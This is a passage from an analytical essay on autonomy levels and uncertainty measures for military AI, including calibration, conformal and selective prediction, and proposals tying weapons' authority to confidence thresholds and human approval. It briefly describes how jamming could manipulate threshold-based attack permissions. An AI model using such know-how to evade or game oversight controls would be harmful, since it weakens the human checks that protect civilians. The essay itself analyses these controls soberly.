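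Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels have no consistent order. A program that chooses targets but needs approval for every strike does more of the choosing than a missile that steers itself to a target a person has chosen. The missile does more of the acting, and there is no good reason to rank either above the other. They also argue that autonomy depends on context. A thermostat can manage on its own in a house but not in an Antarctic winter. Their critique is not independent of the Defense Science Board's, because they quote the Board at length and its report cites earlier work by David Woods, one of Bradshaw's co-authors.

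In a small exercise, Atyabi and colleagues used three published scales to rate an imagined underwater vehicle that has to visit several points despite currents and obstacles. They rated fully autonomous, semi-autonomous and human-operated versions, and judged that none of the scales separated the three clearly. The Draper Laboratory's scale gave every version the same result, because it measures what the vehicle can do and ignores whether the ability comes from the software or from an operator on a good radio link. The comparison did not include Sheridan's ten levels, which do depend on who decides, so the result counts against scales of capability more than against his.

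Splitting automation into functions leaves some objections unanswered. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of types and levels may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. That doubt also applies to the model of Parasuraman and colleagues. The four functions also affect one another. If the analysis software passes on only one target, the commander can only accept or refuse it, even though nobody has automated the choice.

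### In defence of levels

Much of the criticism concerns how officials used the levels. The Defense Science Board describes Sheridan's scale as a vocabulary for the state of an interaction at a given moment, which others wrongly turned into a plan for developing machines. A level can still be informative when it is used for one function at one time.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses levels in this way for software security. The scheme has five levels, from manual work to full autonomy, and sets a maximum level for each action. The maximum depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone can undo it, how much time there is for review, whether an independent check exists and whether an adversary can manipulate the inputs. The same testing program may attack an isolated copy of a network under supervision, but it needs a person's approval to attack a live network.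 Ghanem does not discuss weapons, but the scheme's most important criterion, reversibility, applies easily to them, because nobody can undo a missile strike the way an operator can turn a camera back.

Another argument for levels is that armies need to compare systems, including an enemy's. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, points out that existing measures rely on knowing a machine's goals and design. One of them, by Meakin, is based on the share of changes in the surroundings that a machine handles without its supervisor. A drone that handled 99 changes alone and asked for help once would score 0.99, even if the one request was for permission to attack, which would mean a human was in the loop for the only action that could kill anyone.

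Pittman's alternative uses only what an observer can see. The observer records a machine's actions as a sequence, takes the corresponding sequence from a table of human behaviour, and computes the edit distance, which is roughly the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. For example, if a human driver's sequence is "left, straight, right, stop" and the machine's is "left, right, straight, stop", two substitutions make them match, so the distance is 2. Pittman treats a larger distance as a sign of more autonomy and converts the score into one of five levels, with 2.0 to 2.9 giving level 2. This level is a minimum, because the machine may be capable of more than it shows.

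The measure is an untested theoretical proposal, and its central assumption is weak. A human pilot with unusual habits would score as autonomous, while software that had learned to fly exactly like a person would not. The procedure also discards any action missing from the table of human actions, though a manoeuvre that no person would attempt might be the best evidence of autonomy.

A more basic difficulty for weapons is that a drone with a human on the loop behaves exactly like one with a human out of the loop as long as the supervisor does not intervene. Measuring a drone's movements could not distinguish the two, or settle the dispute over whether operators controlled the Kargu-2 drones in Libya. An observer would also need to see the radio link and the operator's orders.

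### Where an uncertainty bound belongs

If autonomy varies by function, a numerical limit on uncertainty, or uncertainty bound, cannot sensibly apply to a whole system. Suppose an armed drone gives a score of 0.99 that the object below is a rocket launcher, 0.99 that it has the right position and 0.90 that no civilians are nearby. The average is 0.96, so the drone would meet a requirement of 0.95 even though, if the scores are accurate, there is a one-in-ten chance that civilians are nearby. If the errors are also independent, the chance that all three judgments are right is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.88, and the drone would not meet the requirement. A separate limit for each judgment would let an officer see that the risk to civilians is the problem, which neither the average nor the product shows.

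The limit also has to be set for a particular action. A score of 0.94 for "rocket launcher" may be high enough for turning a second camera towards the object, since a mistake wastes only a few seconds of the camera's time, but far too low for firing. A workable rule would name both the action and the judgment it depends on. For example, it might let the drone keep tracking by itself while its score for "rocket launcher" stays above 0.80, but require a person's approval to fire, whatever the score.

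The objection about context applies even to a rule this specific. A limit that engineers chose after tests in open desert may be wrong for the same launcher parked among lorries in a town. An army that sends the drone to both places would need a limit for each, and a way to tell which one applies.

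## What a machine's uncertainty estimate measures

A rule that lets a drone keep tracking while its confidence score stays above 0.80 makes sense only if the score measures what the officer who wrote the rule thinks it measures. People use "confidence" for at least four things, and all of them can come up in a single attack.

Suppose a drone's camera software reports "rocket launcher, 0.95". The 0.95 is a confidence score, which the software calculates with a softmax function. To find out whether reports with that score are right 95 times in 100, someone has to check many of them against the truth. The drone's laser rangefinder puts the object 4,000 metres away, give or take 5 metres, which is the instrument's precision. The officer watching the feed may be fairly sure that the object is a launcher because an informant mentioned one yesterday. That is a degree of belief, and it can draw on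 information that no sensor recorded.

The "give or take" figure measures uncertainty about the rangefinder's error. *Translating Radiometric Requirements for Satellite Sensors to Match International Standards* explains that nobody can know the error in a particular measurement, but people can put a number on their uncertainty about it, usually a standard deviation. *Combining uncertainty components*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the usual interpretation. If the possible values follow a bell curve, there is a "level of confidence" of about 68 per cent that the true distance lies between 3,995 and 4,005 metres. The "give or take" figure has no bearing on the 0.95, because a rangefinder can measure the distance to a farmer's lorry just as precisely.

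### Noise and ignorance

A classifier can be uncertain because the picture is ambiguous, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, or because its training did not cover similar pictures, which is called epistemic uncertainty. At dusk, from far enough away, a launcher and a lorry may produce the same grey blob, and no amount of training will enable the classifier to tell them apart. A launcher of a new design may show up in perfect detail but resemble nothing in the training pictures. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) describes a simple test that compares a new picture with the most similar training examples. If those examples have conflicting labels, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and if they are all very different from the new picture, it is epistemic.

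The two call for different remedies. Flying closer may clear up the blob, while the new design calls for new training pictures or a person who recognises it. A single score doesn't show which remedy is needed, so engineers often train several networks and compare their answers. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 bits when a network gives one label a score of 1, and 1 bit when it splits its score evenly between two labels. The usual formula is:

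total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the separate networks + disagreement between them

The average represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks both give the blob 0.5 for "launcher" and 0.5 for "lorry". The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. For the new design, one network gives 1.0 to "launcher" and the other gives 1.0 to "lorry". The averaged scores are still 0.5 and 0.5, so the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

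The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less secure than the arithmetic suggests. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed the possible explanations to two, which make opposite predictions. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between explanations, but close to zero if it means the number of explanations remaining. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose and fell together across many methods, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. A separate paper with the same short title, *Position* (2026), cites results in which aleatoric measures detected unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic ones, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

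Some uncertainty fits neither category. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that uncertainty can be neither noise nor removable by any amount of further data of the same kind, although one observation of a different kind will remove it. For example, if an inflatable decoy looks exactly like a launcher from above, another million overhead photographs would not help distinguish them, but one radar reading might.

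*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) provides 13 datasets whose true uncertainty is known, so researchers can check the estimates against it. For now, a limit on total uncertainty is safer than a rule that treats epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty differently, for example by referring decisions to a person only when epistemic uncertainty is high. Such a rule would depend on distinguishing the two, which current methods often fail to do.

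### Calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as:

P(the label is right, given a score of *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

Of all the detections that score 0.80, 80 per cent should be right. Suppose that testers collect 1,000 detections with a score of 0.95 and find that 880 are right. The scores implied 50 errors, but there were 120. An officer who chose a limit of 0.95 to accept one error in twenty would get almost one in eight.

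With 1,000 detections, a gap this large can't be bad luck. If 22 of 25 detections were right, the rate would also be 88 per cent, but a perfectly calibrated program would do that badly about one time in eight. Testing a high limit therefore takes many cases.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort the detections into *M* bins by score, work out the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more detections:

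ECE = (n₁/n) × |acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_M/n) × |acc_M − conf_M|

Here *n* is the total number of detections, n₁ is the number in the first bin, acc₁ is the share of that bin's detections that are right, and conf₁ is their average score. If the 1,000 detections are the whole test, the ECE is |0.88 − 0.95| = 0.07. Now add 9,000 detections that score 0.85, of which exactly 85 per cent are right. The ECE falls to 0.1 × 0.07 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.007, even though the detections that score 0.95 are still wrong 12 per cent of the time. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is still 0.07 here. An uncertainty bound should be judged by the gap among detections above the limit.

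A bin can show no gap between its average score and its accuracy even when the scores in it are too high or too low. If half of its detections score 0.91 and are right 99 per cent of the time, and the other half score 0.99 and are right 91 per cent of the time, the average score is 0.95 and 95 per cent of the detections are right.

Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was much more confident than it was accurate, while a small network of a 1990s design was well calibrated. Their favoured remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by a constant before the softmax step. Engineers choose the constant using labelled pictures kept out of training. In our earlier example, the network produced raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0, which gave "rocket launcher" a score of 0.94. Dividing by 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0, and the score drops to 0.74. The label stays the same because "rocket launcher"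 still has the highest number, but the detection would no longer pass a limit of 0.90.

A program can be well calibrated without being useful. In a district where 70 per cent of the vehicles are lorries, a program that outputs "lorry, 0.70" for every vehicle is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help distinguish lorries from other vehicles.

### Confidence from language models

A language model that summarises intelligence or recommends a strike writes text, so its output may not have a single label with a score attached. Engineers can instead estimate its uncertainty by using the probabilities it assigned to its own words, asking it the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree, or asking it how confident it is.

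These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a question about which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, to which the right answer is concave. For the wrong answer, "convex", four methods produced scores of 0.32, 0.59, 0.67 and 1.00. A limit of 0.60 would have stopped the mistake with two of the methods but not the other two. A rule for a language model therefore has to name the method as well as the number.

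Asking a model how confident it is is the easiest method, because it works even when the model's developer doesn't reveal the internal probabilities. But it works badly on small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable settings) give close to the maximum confidence rating more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Almost all their answers would therefore pass a limit based on these ratings.

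Larger models do better, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three companies have since released newer models. The paper graded the stated probabilities with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model gets the lowest expected score by stating its true chance of being right. In our case of 1,000 detections, stating 0.95 gives a score of 0.1105, and stating 0.88 would have given 0.1056.

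Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best result, 0.103. A single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among four answers and stating 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all the probabilities it stated were either close to 25 per cent or between 80 and 100 per cent, so moving a limit from 0.40 to 0.75 would have changed almost nothing.

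The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The honest guesser is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.1875, while a model that is always right and always states 100 per cent confidence scores 0. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of good calibration than the benchmark's name implies.

Developers can also train models to state better probabilities, for example by rewarding them for accurate ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this training can only reward probabilities the model already produces. As a remedy, the paper proposes first training the model on examples with suitable confidence statements.

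### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels. It makes the set large enough to contain the right label in a chosen share of cases. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure, which goes like this for a target of 95 per cent:

1. Engineers set aside some labelled pictures that played no part in training, say 999.
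2. For each picture, they subtract the network's score for the true label from 1. The result is large when the network was badly wrong.
3. They sort the 999 results from smallest to largest and take the 950th. In general, with *n* pictures and a tolerated miss rate of α, they take the result in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose that it is 0.93.
4. For each new picture, the program outputs every label with a score of at least 1 − 0.93 = 0.07.

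For our launcher picture, only "rocket launcher" scores that high, so the output is {rocket launcher}. A blurrier picture with scores of 0.55 for "rocket launcher", 0.40 for "lorry" and 0.05 for "tank" gives {rocket launcher, lorry}.

If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 999, its result is equally likely to rank in any of the 1,000 positions, and in 950 of them the set includes the true label. This holds even for a bad network, though its sets will be large and unhelpful.

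The exact guarantee, leaving aside a technicality about ties, is:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

In the example, the probability is between 0.95 and 0.951, averaged over new pictures and over all the collections of 999 pictures that the engineers might have set aside. With any one collection, the true rate will be a little higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that 1,000 pictures and a target of 90 per cent typically give a rate between 88 and 92 per cent. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones, which is doubtful in war.

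Even when that assumption holds, the guarantee doesn't apply to each case. Suppose that 95 per cent of the pictures show open country and 5 per cent show towns. A program whose sets always contain the right label in open country and never contain it in towns meets the 95 per cent target exactly. An officer about to approve a strike in a town would be relying on a set that doesn't contain the right label, even though the guarantee holds.

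*The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that no method can give a meaningful guarantee for each individual case without assumptions about the data. However, the average miss rate does limit how many cases can have a high miss rate. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives such limits from standard inequalities, the simplest of which is Markov's. If the average miss rate is at most 5 per cent, then at most 10 per cent of cases can have a miss rate of 50 per cent or more, since a larger share would push the average above 5 per cent. Engineers can also aim for a guarantee within groups defined beforehand, which *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as perhaps the simplest compromise. An army could calibrate separately for towns and open country, but it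 would need enough labelled pictures of both, and the guarantee for towns would still be an average over towns that may be very different.

Conformal prediction guarantees a success rate across all cases, but the error rate can be much higher among the cases in which the machine acts. Suppose the machine follows the natural rule of acting when the set contains a single label and referring every other case to a person. Out of 1,000 pictures, 800 get a set with all three labels, which can't be wrong, and 200 get a single label, which is wrong for 50 of them. The sets contain the right label 95 per cent of the time, as guaranteed, but the machine is wrong in a quarter of the cases in which it acts. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring the success rate separately for each size of set, which would reveal the problem.

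### Selective prediction

Selective prediction measures errors only among the cases that the machine answers. The program gives its label if the score reaches a cut-off and otherwise abstains, which in a military system would mean referral. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the two standard measures, where *C* is the number of correct answers, *E* the number of wrong ones and *N* the number of cases:

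share answered = (*C* + *E*) ÷ *N*

error rate = *E* ÷ (*C* + *E*)

A machine that refers every case to a human has no error rate, because the second formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. A low error rate is therefore meaningless without the share of cases the machine answered.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed how a network's error rate trades off against the share of images it classifies, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network was wrong about 6.5 per cent of the time when it classified every image.

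| Target error rate | Measured error rate | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

At a headquarters with 1,000 detections a day, a program that performed the same way would refer about 40 cases under the 5 per cent target and make about 47 errors in the rest. Under the 1 per cent target, it would refer about 214 and make about 7 errors. The stricter target would avoid 40 machine errors but add 174 referrals, some of which people would get wrong.

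Geifman and El-Yaniv's method also comes with a guarantee, because it sets the cut-off so that, with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the true error rate among answered cases stays below the target. This is closer to what a commander needs than the conformal guarantee, though it too is an average and assumes that new cases resemble the test cases. It also needs a lot of data. To show with 99.9 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, testers need at least 688 answered cases without a mistake. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns against interpreting error rates from fewer than 50 answered cases. Even 50 correct answers in a row are compatible with a true error rate of almost 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

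The trade-off is better when right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A program that is right 90 per cent of the time could in principle answer 90 per cent of cases with no errors, if its wrong answers all had the lowest scores. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, analyse why real programs fall short of this. Some of the shortfall comes from pictures that are ambiguous for any program, and some from scores that put cases in the wrong order. The paper shows that common recalibration methods do little to correct the order, because they raise or lower the scores without moving many cases past one another. Temperature scaling, for example, can make a score of 0.95 correspond to a 95 per cent chance of being right, but it will rarely help separate a program's right answers from its wrong ones.

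An army should test whether a machine's uncertainty estimates match its actual error rates, which it needs to set a limit, and whether they rank wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, which keeps referrals down. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), a study of cervical screening, points out that researchers often test only one. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for comparing language models' error rates when they answer the same share of questions, because otherwise a model can look more accurate just by skipping more of them.

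### Uncertainty along a chain

An attack depends on several estimates at once. When the estimates are quantities, such as distances, engineers combine them with the law of propagation of uncertainty. If a result *y* depends on inputs x₁ to x_N, then:

u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here *u* is a standard deviation, cᵢ is how much *y* changes when xᵢ changes by one unit, and *r* is the correlation between two inputs, from −1 to 1. The second sum runs over every pair of inputs. The product u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ) is their covariance, which measures how much their errors vary together. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero. The formula is an approximation that assumes *y* changes in proportion to small changes in the inputs.

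Suppose a drone computes a target's position by adding a measured offset to its own position, and each has an uncertainty of 10 metres in the same direction. If the errors are uncorrelated, the result is uncertain by √(100 + 100), or about 14 metres. If they are perfectly correlated, the covariance term adds another 200 under the square root, and the uncertainty is 20 metres. Leaving out the covariance in the second case would make the position look more precise than it is.

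The formula is for quantities, not for statements that are either true or false. To get a percentage that the target is correct, which Reed, in *Uncertainty Quantification*, wants such systems to pass up to the commander, we have to combine probabilities:

P(all three right) = P(first right) × P(second right, if the first is) × P(third right, if the first two are)

A chain of inference might have three links that must all hold: the camera is pointing at the right place, the coordinates are correct, and the object matches an intelligence report about that place. If each is 95 per cent certain and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, each link would have to be about 98.3 per cent certain. If the 95 per cent estimates are too high and each link is right only 88 per cent of the time, like the detections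 in the calibration example, all three hold about 68 per cent of the time.

These three links are unlikely to be independent, because they all rely on satellite navigation. Suppose that jamming makes all three wrong in 4 per cent of missions and that their other errors are independent. Each link is still right 95 per cent of the time, but the chance that all three are right rises to about 93 per cent. If all their errors were shared, it would be 95 per cent. Shared errors raise this chance because they fall on the same missions, which leaves more missions without any error.

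The effect reverses when sensors are supposed to check one another. Suppose three sensors each identify the object as a launcher, and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about once in 8,000 cases, but if a good decoy fools all three in 4 per cent of cases, that rises to about once in 25. Testing each sensor separately would show 95 per cent accuracy either way, so all three must be tested on the same decoys to find out whether their errors are independent.

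## Proposals that tie autonomy to a required level of certainty

Several authors want to use a machine's uncertainty estimate to determine how much the machine may do without a person. Reed, a major in the U.S. Air Force, published the most explicit proposal in *Air & Space Operations Review* in 2023. She thinks that the armed forces need to observe, decide and act faster than an enemy, and that software can help. She also thinks that no single answer can settle whether a machine may decide to destroy something, and would have the Pentagon answer separately for different kinds of action, partly with numbers.

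### Reed's proposal

Reed's proposal begins with a military standard that would require every digital system, with or without AI, to attach an uncertainty figure to each piece of data. Some figures would come from measurements of an instrument's accuracy, and others from statistical estimates. Her example is the device that reads fault codes from an F-16 fighter. The device contains no AI, but someone may later combine its readings with those of the whole fleet and use them in a model that forecasts repairs. The model can allow for errors in the readings only if the device recorded how uncertain they were.

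Software would then use the law of propagation of uncertainty to combine the figures into one figure for the decision. Reed expects this to work for an engagement involving a wing or a battalion. For a whole campaign, it might take too much computing power, and the combined uncertainty might approach 100 per cent, which would make the combined figure useless as a guide. She argues that the individual figures would still help, since staff could see which input contributed most to the uncertainty. A more immediate obstacle is that many of the figures don't exist yet, partly because measuring them is expensive.

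Next, the Pentagon would sort military actions into those a machine may never do alone, those it may sometimes or partly do alone, and those it may always do alone. It could then set a minimum level of certainty for each category, for particular actions, or for both. The minimum would depend on how critical the action is.

Taken literally, a minimum certainty score makes a difference only for actions in the "sometimes" category. The score can't change whether a machine may release a bomb by itself if that is never allowed, or point a camera if that is always allowed. Reed doesn't discuss it, but a minimum for a "never" action could still apply to the machine's part in it, for example by setting how sure the software must be before it recommends a target to a person.

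She gives one numerical example, about tracking objects in orbit. A model matches infrared sensor data to a particular space vehicle and outputs how certain the match is.

| Certainty of the match | What the machine may do |
|---|---|
| Above 95% | Update the National Space Defense Center's catalogue automatically |
| Between 75% and 95% | Try to match the object to signals intelligence that is itself more than 75% certain, or send the information to a person to verify |
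| Below 75% | Reed names no rule |

The missing rule matters because the machine could discard a weak match, keep watching the object or alert a person, with different consequences. A newly launched satellite of an unfamiliar type is likely to produce a weak match, so if the machine discarded weak matches, the catalogue could miss the objects that analysts most want to know about.

For the middle band, Reed doesn't specify whether a successful match to signals intelligence would allow the automatic update. It might not if the infrared match and the signals match are each 75 per cent certain and their errors are independent. If the object was equally likely beforehand to be the suspected satellite or something else, each match triples the odds, so together they raise them to nine to one, or 90 per cent, which is still below the 95 per cent limit. If there were ten equally likely candidates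 beforehand, each match must have been much stronger evidence to reach 75 per cent, and the two together give about 98.8 per cent. Whether the two scores together reach the limit therefore depends on how likely the identification was before the matches.

*Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) gives a complete set of rules for civilian software that repairs faults in charging stations. At a confidence of 0.90 or more, the software acts and only logs the action. From 0.85 to 0.90, it acts and notifies an operator. From 0.70 to 0.85, it recommends an action and waits up to four hours for approval. From 0.50 to 0.70, it passes the case up with all the details, and below 0.50 it requires a human expert. Some actions, such as changing emergency stop systems, are off limits to the software at any confidence, which makes them a clear example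 of Reed's "never" category. A military version would also have to specify what happens if the operator doesn't respond in time. If the software then went ahead, the operator would be able to veto an action, but the software would not need the operator's approval.

Reed's satellite example concerns a database entry, which someone can correct. She gives no figure for a drone watching a possible target, where a mission commander decides whether to attack.

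### Permissions and loop levels

Reed's categories of "never", "sometimes" and "always" set out what a machine is permitted to do by itself. They differ from the levels in, on and out of the loop, which depend on what happens if the person says nothing and on whether the person can stop the machine.

Reed's rule permits automatic catalogue updates with people either on the loop or out of it. An analyst who sees each update coming and can cancel it is on the loop, while people are out of the loop if the updates go through at night with nobody watching.

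"Never by itself" is closer to having a human in the loop, since nothing happens without a person, but it also covers work people do entirely by hand. The middle category combines two arrangements that have little in common. A machine that "sometimes" acts by itself handles some cases from start to finish and leaves others to people, while one that "partly" acts by itself does the same share of the work every time, as a guided missile does.

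*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates an agent's permission to take part in an action from its freedom to carry it out. Its five levels of autonomy, from lowest to highest, are observing, making proposals, acting only after approval, acting alone within set limits, and delegating work to other software. An agent could therefore have permission to take part in an action but only by making proposals. Acting only after approval corresponds to having a human in the loop. The definition of acting alone doesn't specify whether anyone can stop the agent, so that level covers having a human either on the loop or out of it.

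### A controller with a dial

Lowrance and colleagues presented a more elaborate system for the targeting cycle at a 2022 conference. It chooses how many of a target's processing steps people must check. They considered a single cut-off for the classifier's confidence score too crude, because it could easily overload the analysts or let too many errors through.

The design also lets commanders accept more risk in some battles than in others. A commander in a dense city, for example, may want more caution than one fighting in open country or one whose troops are about to be overrun. Commanders would find it hard to express this as a confidence threshold, so the design gives them a dial marked with levels of risk tolerance. A single dial doesn't help much when a commander has reasons to turn it both up and down, as when troops are about to be overrun in a dense city.

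The controller combines the dial with the classifier's confidence by means of fuzzy logic, a method that lets a number belong partly to one category and partly to another. It works like this:

1. The controller converts each input, on a scale from 0 to 100, into degrees of "low", "moderate" and "high".
2. It applies a rule to each combination of categories. For example, low confidence and low tolerance require maximum checking, and high confidence and high tolerance require minimum checking.
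3. It gives each rule a weight by multiplying the two degrees of membership.
4. It averages the results, counting minimum checking as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1.
5. An average below 0.25 leads to minimum checking, one above 0.75 leads to maximum checking, and anything else leads to moderate checking.

In Lowrance and colleagues' worked example, the confidence is 66, which counts as half moderate and half high, and the commander's tolerance is 33, which counts as half low and half moderate. This activates four rules, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The text gives the result of only one of these rules and leaves the other three to a diagram. The values marked "assumed" below follow the pattern of the rules stated in the text.

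| Confidence | Risk tolerance | Weight | Checking required | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.25 | Moderate (stated) | 0.5 |
| High | Moderate | 0.25 | Minimum (assumed) | 0 |
| Moderate | Low | 0.25 | Maximum (assumed) | 1 |
| High | Low | 0.25 | Moderate (assumed) | 0.5 |

The average is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the controller chooses moderate checking. Any values in the other three rows would give the same result, as long as higher confidence and higher tolerance never lead to more checking. The average would then be between 0.25 and 0.75, and both of those limits count as moderate.

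Under moderate checking, the software carries out every step before the final authorisation, but a person must inspect its work if the classifier's confidence or the estimated risk fails to meet a "stringent" threshold. A confidence of 66 would presumably fail, so an analyst would look at this detection. The design therefore still relies on a fixed threshold, although avoiding one was a reason for using fuzzy logic. The cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75 cause a similar problem, because a tiny change in the score of a detection close to either one can switch its level of checking, even though the average changes smoothly.

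The commander's tolerance setting can matter as much as the confidence score. In another example, Lowrance and colleagues treat a confidence score of 80 as 85 per cent high and 15 per cent moderate. If the commander's tolerance is entirely high, the average can't exceed 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, and the detection gets minimum checking. If the tolerance is entirely low, the assumed values in the table give 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.575, and the same detection gets moderate checking.

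A person must authorise the attack under all three levels of checking, so the human stays in the loop for that action. The controller changes only the steps before authorisation. With minimum checking, the officer who authorises the attack may be the first person to examine the target. Lowrance and colleagues call this last check a "failsafe" and rely on it to argue that some detections can safely skip the earlier checks.

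The paper reports no experiment. One of its ideas for future work is to replace the rules with a program that learns how much checking is needed from whether people had to correct its past decisions. Such a program would need some random inspections, because people can't correct mistakes in work they never see.

Pfaff (2026), who co-wrote the paper, has since limited the kinds of output to which such scores apply. *From Reliability to Fit* argues that measures of reliability work well for a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check its answers, but much less well for plans, forecasts and judgments of enemy intent. A plan that failed may still have been the best one available, so its failure doesn't prove that the software was wrong to recommend it. By this argument, a limit on uncertainty could govern the identification of a rocket launcher, but not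 a prediction that the enemy will move it tonight.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Later authors have made the machine's authority change during a mission. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, use an equation instead of a fixed limit:

rate of change of authority = *k*₁ × trust + *k*₂ × shared awareness − *k*₃ × uncertainty

Trust is the person's trust in the AI, shared awareness is how far the person and the AI agree about the situation, and uncertainty describes the surroundings. Uncertainty in this sense differs from a confidence score, because a classifier can give its answer a high score even in a chaotic city.

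They tried the model on an imaginary plan to disable an air-defence network in a coastal city with a cyberattack, so that aircraft could get through. A person and an AI have an hour to judge whether the strike would be proportionate. With the starting values in the paper, the equation gives:

0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18

The result is positive, so the AI's authority grows at first, even though Maathuis and Cools describe the uncertainty as elevated. Authority would fall at that point only if the uncertainty exceeded 1.07. If uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, that can't happen, so authority can fall only after trust or shared awareness has dropped. In the simulation, trust collapsed after about half an hour, and so did the AI's authority.

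The simulated strike had a positive proportionality score for only 44 per cent of the hour, which Maathuis and Cools interpret as a reason to delay, change or abandon it. But in their model, the strike's military advantage falls when the AI loses authority, although disabling a real air-defence network is worth the same whoever plans the attack. The 44 per cent figure therefore reflects this assumption and isn't evidence that adjusting authority in this way leads to lawful decisions.

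Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, has proposed rules for individual actions in two articles for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. In the first, from June 2026, the level of autonomy depends on the stakes. A drone might reposition itself without asking, but it would need a person's approval to strike near protected civilian buildings. If no approval came within a limited time, it would abort. It would also hand control to a person whenever trust in its data dropped. A separate mechanism outside the AI would enforce these rules, so that an enemy could not bypass them by deceiving the AI.

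Oktenli's second article for the Modern War Institute, from August, argues that a machine's permissions should shrink immediately but return slowly. Suppose that a weapon may attack only while its score is at least 0.95, and that successive readings are 0.97, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98. With a simple limit, the weapon loses its permission at the second reading, regains it at the third, loses it again at the fourth and regains it at the fifth. An enemy who can jam the sensors in short bursts could exploit this to influence when the weapon attacks. If the rule required three good readings in a row to restore permission, the weapon would still lose it at the second reading but would regain it only at the seventh.

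He declines to set a universal number, because a gun that protects a base from a mass of incoming missiles needs a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians. His own drone design, described in *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026), has a similar structure. It combines the trustworthiness of several sensors into one estimate, which sets one of four levels of authority. He tested it 250 times in a browser-based simulation, with problems such as false satellite-navigation signals. The drone changed its level of authority in about 150 milliseconds of simulated time, and real hardware may be slower.

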